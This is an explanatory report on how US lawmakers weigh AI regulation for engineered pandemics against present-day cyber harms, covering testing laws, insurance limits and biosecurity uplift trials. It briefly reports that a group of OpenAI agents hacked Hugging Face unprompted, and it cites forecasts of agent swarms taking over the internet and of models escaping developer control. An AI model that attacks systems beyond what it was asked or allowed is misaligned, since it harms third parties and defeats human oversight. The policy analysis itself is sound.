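# Regulating AI for rare catastrophes and for present-day cyber harms

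## The dispute and its basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. US lawmakers have argued since 2023 over how to regulate these models. Much of the argument concerns misuse, which means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as opposed to the system causing harm by itself. The two kinds of misuse that come up most often are engineered pandemics and cyberattacks. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, but nobody has caused one with the help of AI, and nobody is likely to in any single year. A single cyberattack does far less damage, but cyberattacks already happen, and investigators can count the victims.

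People who disagree about which danger legislators should give more weight may still want the same law, such as a requirement to test models before release. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for such a requirement, mainly because of biological risks (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether its models could supply the expertise needed for a biological attack. The models could supply it only in part and unreliably, but Amodei expected that within two or three years, without guardrails, models might supply all of it.

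Amodei made nearly the same demand in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would still cover biological weapons, along with cybersecurity, loss of control and the automation of research. But as evidence that the time had come, he now cited a cyber example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company had held it back that April. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

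Legislators can vote for the testing duty for different reasons. Some may find the pandemic too speculative but want to prevent cyberattacks, while others may see cybercrime as a police matter but worry about a pandemic. The reason they choose still affects what testers look for and how strict the pass mark should be, and it determines what evidence should persuade a later legislature to repeal the duty.

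### Uplift, safeguards and expected harm

Most arguments about misuse depend on uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that repeats what any university library holds gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of Anthropic's periodic reports on the misuse it detects, defines uplift more narrowly, as the additional harm an attacker did with AI, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the operation. That definition suits crimes that have already happened, but researchers have to use tests to estimate uplift for a pandemic that hasn't happened.

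Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks. Developers can set them differently for different customers. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its models with fewer blocks on cyber work (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Safeguards have a well-known weakness in open-source models, which anyone can download. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that an attacker can then remove the built-in protections.

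A tail risk is an outcome with a low probability and a severity far above the usual range. One way to set a tail risk beside an everyday one is to work out the expected harm of each, which is the number of attempts in a period, times the chance that one succeeds, times the harm done by a success. With figures invented for the purpose:

- Cyberattacks: 10,000 attempts a year × a 1 in 10 chance × $100,000 = $100 million a year.
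- Engineered pandemic: 1 attempt every ten years × a 1 in 1,000 chance × $1 trillion = $100 million a year.

The two products are equal, but the first is easier to check. The first line implies about a thousand successful attacks every year, so an insurer could compare the estimate with actual claims within months. The second implies a 99 per cent chance that a century passes without a success. If the analyst had put the chance of success ten times too low, the true expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but a century would still pass without a success about nine times in ten, and nobody would learn of the mistake. Uplift can increase any of the factors, because AI may lead more people to try, help more of them to succeed, or make each success more damaging.

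### Three grades of evidence

The two arguments rely on different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from mixing them. Observed harm has already happened and can be counted. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives many examples. Criminals using its models broke into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. It is harder to say how much of the victims' loss to attribute to AI, since nobody can observe the same crimes without it. Anthropic also suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, but it says this total is hard to estimate, and the figure includes cybercrime that did not involve AI.

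A demonstrated capability is something an AI system has done in a test, whether or not anyone has been harmed. One example is what Mythos Preview did with software flaws in April 2026. Such a result shows that the tool works, but not who will get it or what they will do with it. The first users of Mythos were companies repairing their own software.

A modelled scenario is a harm that has not happened, whose probability analysts estimate from assumptions and expert judgement. The engineered pandemic is the standard example. Amodei's 2023 testimony combined this grade of evidence with demonstrated capability. Tests had found that models could supply some of the missing expertise, and he projected that they would soon supply all of it. His request for legislation rested mostly on the projection.

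Roughly, the cyber case draws on observed harm and the biological case on modelled scenarios. Broad surveys of the evidence support this distinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of cyberattacks and fraud as strong and the harm already done as substantial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which involved more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, describes accounts of AI-aided cyberattacks as more frequent and more detailed than a year earlier. On biology, it reports that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it reflects the limits of the tests and does not show that any novice has succeeded.

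The rough guide fails in both directions, however. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned scientists whose biological research with its models might have served a weapons programme. Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the purpose was legitimate, though the scientists had evaded its controls and disguised their work. The case is not an observed harm, because nobody was hurt, but it is more than a scenario, because it involved real people and projects. Such cases are best treated as evidence about the number of attempts, with the intent in doubt.

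Cyber risk also includes modelled scenarios. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Thousands of ordinary data thefts do not make this forecast any better founded, and it needs the same scrutiny as a forecast about a pandemic.

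### From the 2023 testimony to the calls for a slowdown

After the Senate hearing, the main legislative fight took place in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models, and the firms that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), objected chiefly that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Anthropic had meanwhile backed laws requiring disclosure, which was less than Amodei had asked of the Senate. Amodei later explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. One of the disclosure laws Anthropic backed was SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047.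 Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

Mythos then moved the argument to Washington. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. By the end of June, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount, the White House had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models before release, banned access to Mythos worldwide, and lifted the ban again. During the summer a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, although nobody had asked them to attack it. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. The heads of rival companies agreed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of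 Google DeepMind, who, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports, had already proposed an industry body to test models before release. President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to the public radio station WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

The grounds for the slowdown differed from those of 2023. In the September essay, Amodei lists bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but attributes the change of mind to the growing role of AI in building the next generation of AI and to the Hugging Face attack. Neither is a pandemic, and the attack was not misuse, since no person directed the agents at their target. Amodei says the attack did minimal economic damage. It matters to the argument because of what more capable agents might do if they behaved the same way.

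### What California law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 gives "catastrophic risk" a legal definition. The law's text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling or release of such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage to property, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon; carrying out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an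 act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

One definition thus covers both an engineered pandemic and a very large cyberattack, and the legislature's findings name hacking and biological attacks side by side. But the definition covers expert help to a human weapon-maker and not help to a human hacker, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only where the model acts without meaningful oversight. In most of the operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026, AI executed or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to meaningful oversight. If it does, most of the cyber harm that investigators can count today lies outside the definition, regardless of whether any single incident cost a billion dollars.

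The definition also includes a test of uplift, without using the word. It excludes any risk from information that the public could find in much the same form without a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model).

The threshold is low compared with the disaster usually cited as a catastrophe in these debates. Fifty-one serious injuries from one incident would meet it, while Amodei's essay of June 2026 concerns biological weapons that could threaten millions, so "catastrophic" covers harms that differ in scale by about five orders of magnitude. Not all lawmakers use the word in California's sense. The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. People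 who disagree about whether a risk is catastrophic may therefore have different amounts of harm in mind.

### The main camps

Amodei and others who argue from the risk of catastrophe want binding tests before release, with biological weapons among the main risks to test for. Some members of Congress argue from actual incidents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cite the Hugging Face attack in support of their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, want the government to build expertise and defences now, so that it has options besides a crackdown or doing nothing in the next crisis. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *AI Biorisk*, an early-2024 issue of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, preferred to control DNA synthesis and laboratories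 and leave the models alone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the strictest limits, and plan a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently.

Advocates of laissez-faire, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, oppose nearly all of them and dismiss most of these dangers as hypotheticals. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that even Sacks has conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos are "more on the real side".

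## The case from engineered pandemics, premise by premise

Amodei, former biosecurity officials and scholars of liability each defend parts of the case for regulating AI because of engineered pandemics. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.
2. AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely.
3. A pandemic spreads by itself and nobody can undo it, so waiting for a first case would cost too much.
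4. Developers, insurers and courts will not prevent one unprompted, because most of the loss would fall on other people and would exceed what any company could pay.
5. Rules on developers would lower the risk at a bearable cost.

The conclusion is that governments should impose such rules before an attack happens.

### Premise 1: an engineered pandemic could kill millions

Natural pandemics supply most of the evidence that a disease can kill on this scale. The influenza of 1918 killed as many as 50 million people. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank convened the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board to judge how ready the world was. In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, the board's report *A World at Risk* estimated that a contagion similar to the 1918 influenza would now kill 50 to 80 million. COVID-19 then killed 7 million people by the official count,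 and *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024) put the excess deaths above 28 million. An engineered disease would only have to match these natural ones for the premise to hold, and the board listed deliberate release as one way a lethal pandemic might begin.

Some writers make the larger claim that an engineered pandemic could end humanity. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30, where an existential catastrophe means extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His figure for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord's chapter supports neither number.

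On natural pandemics, Thorstad relies largely on facts that Ord accepts. The great plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in some regions, and civilisation there recovered. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord concedes that natural pandemics are unlikely to cause extinction and attributes most of the risk to permanent collapse, but Thorstad finds no argument for a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a collapse.

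Ord's case on engineered pandemics starts from laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes and the spread of biological know-how. Thorstad replies that none of these supports a risk near 1 in 30. A thousand-page study of risky pathogen research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, yet an expert whom Thorstad quotes judged that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also fears that as the tools spread, someone who wants to destroy humanity will acquire them. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with chemical weapons and failed to make a biological one. Thorstad denies that the cult had that aim, and adds that Ord also needed to show that such groups will gain the means to achieve it.

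Readers raised two good points against the essay. Thorstad had remarked that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe, and a commenter answered that the proper comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. Readers also noted, correctly, that nothing known in 2023 could show what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. Given these points, Ord's estimate could be right, but neither is a reason to choose 1 in 30 over a number a thousand times smaller.

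The argument for regulation doesn't need the estimate, because the 80 million deaths that Thorstad cites as falling short of extinction would still be a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, accept expected-harm calculations for biological risks. They reject extending them to human extinction through AI and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Extinction matters mainly to people who count the lives of future generations, because counting those lives can make even a tiny probability of extinction outweigh every other danger.

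Another part of Thorstad's evidence does weaken the premise. He cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect that any real bioterrorist attack would use poor materials and crude methods and kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios suppose. Millions of deaths are possible but not the typical result of an attempt, so any estimate of expected harm has to assume a low chance of success.

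### Premise 2: AI makes one more likely

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study, argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving new actors abilities that only state programmes used to have. The best objection is that biology requires physical work. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, points out that carrying out a research protocol written by a model still takes a capable person, synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and writes that AI has not yet removed those barriers. But the premise requires only that AI raises the chance of a pandemic, and because a successful attack could kill millions, even an increase too small for any test to measure could matter. The size of the increase is disputed, as is whether tests have shown one at all.

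### Premise 3: waiting for a first case would cost too much

Societies usually regulate a new technology after it has done some harm. Aircraft became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers then corrected the fault. This trial and error works when each failure is small compared with what people learn from it, and when they can withdraw the faulty product. A pandemic meets neither condition. The first failure might be catastrophic, and nobody can recall a virus or, if the attacker used one, an open-weight (downloadable) model.

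COVID-19 shows how little time there is to react. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported to the WHO's member states, reconstructed the first weeks. Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice on 30 December 2019, and the WHO learned of the outbreak the next day. On 20 January, Chinese experts publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, with 830 reported cases. When the WHO declared an international emergency a week later, 18 other countries already had cases, and by 4 February China had confirmed 20,471. Increased testing probably accounts for some of that rise. The panel praised the diligence of the doctors who raised the alarm, so an outbreak can spread roughly this fast even when the people nearest to it do their job well.

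Not every outbreak becomes a pandemic, however. South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, ended after 185 cases and 38 deaths. Thorstad cites evidence that controls in Wuhan and its province had reduced cases by a factor of up to 67 by the end of February 2020. An engineered disease might also die out early and serve as a warning, as a plane crash does. But a policy of waiting for such a warning relies on the first outbreak being small, which legislators cannot ensure.

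Panjabi offers a more serious alternative to acting at once, which is to wait for an agreed sign that comes well before any deaths. In 2023, after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president immediately. He advised against it because his team had already agreed that the signal for action would be sustained spread between people, and emergency-room data from nearby showed no unusual number of cases. He wants triggers for AI and biology to be agreed in the same way. One would be evidence that somebody without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. Another would be proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

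Panjabi's triggers add a stage between doing nothing and imposing full restrictions, which weakens the step from "we cannot wait for a first case" to "we must restrict models now". Rules are still needed to make sure that somebody looks for the signs and decides beforehand what each one will set off. Panjabi concludes that independent evaluators must test models before release, because voluntary disclosure by companies is not enough. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that AI had that year crossed a threshold in its capacity for biological attack. Panjabi agrees that it crossed a line, and complains that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for rules that produce early information, such as compulsory testing, but a weaker reason for blocking models that have shown none of the agreed signs.

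Regulation can also do irreversible harm, because people may die while a rule holds up a model that would have helped to find a vaccine. Tokson (2024), a law professor who defends early regulation in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, accepts that rules would be unjustified if the benefits they impeded outweighed the harms. Whether waiting to regulate does "too much" harm therefore depends on comparing that harm with the benefits that rules would impede, and the speed of contagion bears only on the harm.

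### Premise 4: developers, insurers and courts will not prevent it unprompted

A company weighs a precaution against the losses it would bear itself, and bankruptcy limits those losses. The World Bank has estimated that an influenza pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would cost the modern economy $3 trillion. Suppose that a developer is worth $300 billion, as investors valued OpenAI in March 2025, and that some precaution would cut the chance of its models enabling such a pandemic by 1 in 10,000:

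- Value of the precaution to the world: $3 trillion × 1/10,000 = $300 million.
- Value to the company: at most $300 billion × 1/10,000 = $30 million.

If the precaution costs $100 million, it is worth the money to the world, but a company that considers only its own finances will refuse to pay for it. The threat of lawsuits does not change the company's calculation, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. Legal scholars call such a firm judgment-proof.

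An insurer could close the gap by covering the rest of the loss and demanding precautions in return. But Trout, who works for a firm that insures AI risks, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that no company has assembled more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is less than one per cent of $3 trillion. AI-specific cover is far smaller. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the head of a British AI insurer told the paper that the billions in cover the largest developers want do not exist anywhere. Insurers are also narrowing their ordinary policies. Standard American forms dating from January 2026 let them exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). Anthropic has told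 prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Courts act only after the harm, and the victims carry the burden of proof. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes that burden as substantial where plaintiffs must show that an AI developer was at fault. After a pandemic, plaintiffs would also have to trace the outbreak to one person and show that it would not have happened without the model's help. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would restrict such suits further by protecting developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published safety reports. OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Experts told Fortune (2026)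 that they thought it unlikely to pass.

Insurers do have a respectable record with some rare disasters. According to Trout, the premiums they charged nuclear plants implied a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study had estimated once in 20,000. A later analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Life insurers, who model pandemics routinely, came through COVID-19 fairly well. But nuclear insurance developed with government intervention. Utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable cover, and in 1957 Congress made insurance compulsory, clarified who would be liable and committed the government to covering losses above a limit. Trout wants something similar for AI, with large developers required to carry substantial insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together.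 This supports the premise because it is a proposal for regulation.

Trout disagrees with the premise about why companies take too little care. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion judgment, but that several start-ups could not. Even so, he concludes that the race for market share distorts the industry more than inability to pay does. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. The argument from bankruptcy still holds for a loss of $3 trillion, since that is 150 times the sum Trout tested. But if he is right about the race, even a developer rich enough to pay would hurry, and compulsory insurance alone would not slow it down.

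Developers also do a good deal voluntarily. They already apply safeguards, and the heads of several companies have signed a letter asking for synthesis screening (checks on orders for custom DNA). On 6 October 2026 some of the largest developers signed a voluntary White House accord, promising internal monitoring and independent assessments of risks, including biological ones. Panjabi objects that the accord largely leaves each company to decide what its safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The premise is too strong if it means companies will do nothing. But they have reason to do less than the danger warrants, and the least careful of them may matter most, since an attacker can choose whose model to use.

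Governments also neglect rare disasters, as their record on pandemic preparedness shows. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported in 2019 that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person a year. That is at most about $16 billion a year worldwide, which would pay for itself if it averted one pandemic on the scale of 1918 about every two centuries. The board described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend during a scare and forget afterwards. The Independent Panel later counted 16 reports by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and found that governments had never carried out most of the recommendations.

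Pandemic preparation remained neglected after COVID-19. In 2020 the board estimated that preparing would cost $5 a person, while the world had already spent $11 trillion on its response, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020). Four years later Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, who had led the Independent Panel, judged the world still unprepared and called for another $10 to $15 billion a year in international finance for poorer countries. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor blame the neglect on voters, who reward politicians for relief but not for preparation.

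Those prices deserve some doubt, because the Independent Panel found that the usual scores of national preparedness had failed to predict how well countries coped with COVID-19. The United States had the highest overall score on one index. A country could therefore have spent its $2 a head, improved its score and still done badly. The record is also awkward for advocates of regulation, because the same governments that neglected pandemics would supervise AI developers. The best answer is that a testing duty needs less sustained effort than a health system. It applies to a handful of companies, which can bear most of the cost, and it stays in force until a legislature repeals it. But a regulator still needs money and skilled staff every year, and those are easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong.

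### Premise 5: rules on developers would lower the risk at a bearable cost

Amodei and Panjabi chiefly ask for rules requiring outside testing before release and safeguards against biological misuse. The cost of these rules depends on how widely they apply. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that broad AI rules favour large companies because small ones cannot afford compliance departments. He would confine special rules to abilities that are new in kind, such as helping people without scientific training work towards a biological weapon, and leave scheduling software and tutoring programs to existing law. Such narrow rules would cost most AI firms nothing.

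It is harder to say whether they would lower the risk, because an attacker might get the same help elsewhere. Frazier points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced open-weight model for less than the leading American laboratories spend. He infers that many more organisations can reach the frontier than people had assumed, and that nobody can oversee everyone who might misuse such models. If an equally capable model is free to download from abroad, a safeguard on an American model only changes which model the attacker uses.

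This objection is stronger the more attackers would switch to another model. In the earlier example, a precaution is worth $300 million to the world and costs $100 million. It is still worth having if half of the people it stops find equivalent help in another model, since its value falls to $150 million, but not if four in five do, since its value then falls to $60 million. The proportion depends on how far the freely available models trail the restricted ones, and on whether the gap covers the abilities that matter for making a weapon. Where they trail by a year, a rule on developers delays these attackers by about a year. That delay is useful if governments spend it on vaccines, disease surveillance and screening, though their record gives little reason to expect that they will.

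Defenders of the rules can answer that governments could close the gap by applying the same tests to open-weight models released on their own territory and by seeking agreement abroad. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. But a ban on use would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a capable model, and a would-be mass murderer would ignore it.

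A better answer is that every attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, whichever model he consults. Panjabi wants wider screening by the companies that synthesise DNA and by the automated laboratories that customers operate remotely, and notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not moved since January. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go further, proposing work on prevention, detection, tracing the culprit and response, so that an attack would achieve less. These measures work against users of any model, foreign or open. But they don't make the case for a rule on AI developers, because the burden falls on DNA suppliers, laboratories and health agencies. The more easily attackers can switch models, the less a rule on developers can achieve by itself, and the more of the effort should go into these other measures.

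### Which premises the conclusion needs

Most of the premises are empirical. Evidence could in principle settle how many people a pandemic could kill, how fast it spreads, how much insurers will cover and how many attackers would switch models, even where nobody yet knows the answer. The value judgements are in the phrases "cost too much" and "bearable cost". Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much delay to medical research is acceptable in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of mass death.

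The case also has an unstated premise, that a state may restrict people because of a danger whose probability is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies in his essay that this principle would rule out a great many existing laws, and that regulators have long acted on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. How they should choose when the probabilities are unreliable is a separate question. The two sides disagree less about pandemics than they did, since Narayanan and Kapoor now say that governments badly underinvest in protection against them.

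The conclusion does not depend on a risk of extinction, and it could hold without premise 3. Regulators test new medicines before sale even though the harm from a bad drug does not spread by itself. Without contagion and irreversibility, the case for rules on AI would resemble the ordinary case for testing medicines, with less urgency and more room for experiment. The conclusion could also hold if premise 4 said only that a few developers are careless, because the rules would then constrain those few.

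The argument fails without premise 2. If AI adds nothing to the danger, rules on developers have no purpose, although the case for vaccines and synthesis screening is just as strong. The argument also fails if attackers would simply switch to models that the rules don't cover. The evidence about contagion, death tolls and the limits of insurance comes mostly from the history of pandemics and finance, and doesn't depend on AI. The two premises the conclusion cannot do without are both about AI, and there is much less historical evidence for them.

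## Whether AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely

There is no AI-aided epidemic to study, so researchers have tested what models know about biology, run trials of what people can do with the models' help, and asked experts to estimate the risk. The cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 provide another kind of evidence. The findings are mixed, mostly because models have become very good at answering questions about biology but have given beginners much less help in the laboratory.

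### Knowledge tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical work in a virology laboratory, such as finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, and left out openly hazardous material. Even specialists score low because they must select every correct answer to a question. In 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts on questions that matched their fields, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

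In April 2026 SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a knowledge test before the model's release. It scored 52 per cent, more than any expert who had taken the test. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54 per cent in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every expert on SecureBio's three other knowledge tests, including one on facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know, where it scored 68 per cent.

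SecureBio combines results like these in its Bio Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The method comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general AI ability. A public dashboard shows the scores for more than three years of models from nine companies. SecureBio launched it to show how fast scores rise and when tests become too easy. Scores have clearly risen from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company, but only because developers have made them refuse risky questions. To measure a model's knowledge despite these refusals, testers need the developer to switch its filters off, as OpenAI did for both of SecureBio's 2026 assessments.

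These tests show that the best models know more practical virology than the specialists who took them, but not that anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new model in November, describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. SecureBio accepts the distinction, and its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, which urges governments to get ready for a model with dangerous biological abilities, points out that an AI can attack a computer system directly, without the physical work that biology requires. A reader of the essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher index made a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory and not just better at structured tests, a question that only trials with people can answer.

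### Trials with people

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first such trials in January 2024. Small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well, and experts scored the plans. Access to a model made no significant difference to the scores. The main comparison had only 36 participants, who used 2023 models with their refusals in place, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

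Anthropic later ran similar trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan and the control group had only basic internet resources. The group with AI did somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In 2026 the company repeated the trial with biologists who had PhDs. Those with AI scored clearly higher than those without, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. These trials measured only planning on paper, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

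Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this result with the laboratory evidence. Novices with AI still did worse than the models alone, so most of the gain seems to have come from novices imperfectly passing on what the models already knew. The written and multiple-choice results are also limited by the small sample of ten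 people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where most of the team works, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the strongest models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in four-hour sessions, without instruction, on five tasks that represented the skills needed to build a virus. The staff assessing the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

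The trial's preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

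Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small reduction to more than a doubling. The trial gave no sign that modest gains at each step multiply into a large one over a whole project, since the estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.32. With nine successes in all, though, it could hardly have detected such an effect.

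The trial's main weakness is its small number of successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger sample would help, and it is possible to recruit one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a July study comparing a pre-release model with internet access, invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable red teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But running laboratory work for eight weeks costs far more than setting questions, which is why the earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues found had at most ten participants.

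Participants in the trial had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, so their success rates would overstate what the same people could do outside the trial. But the models date from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More skilled users with better models might gain more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

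### The objection from hands-on skill

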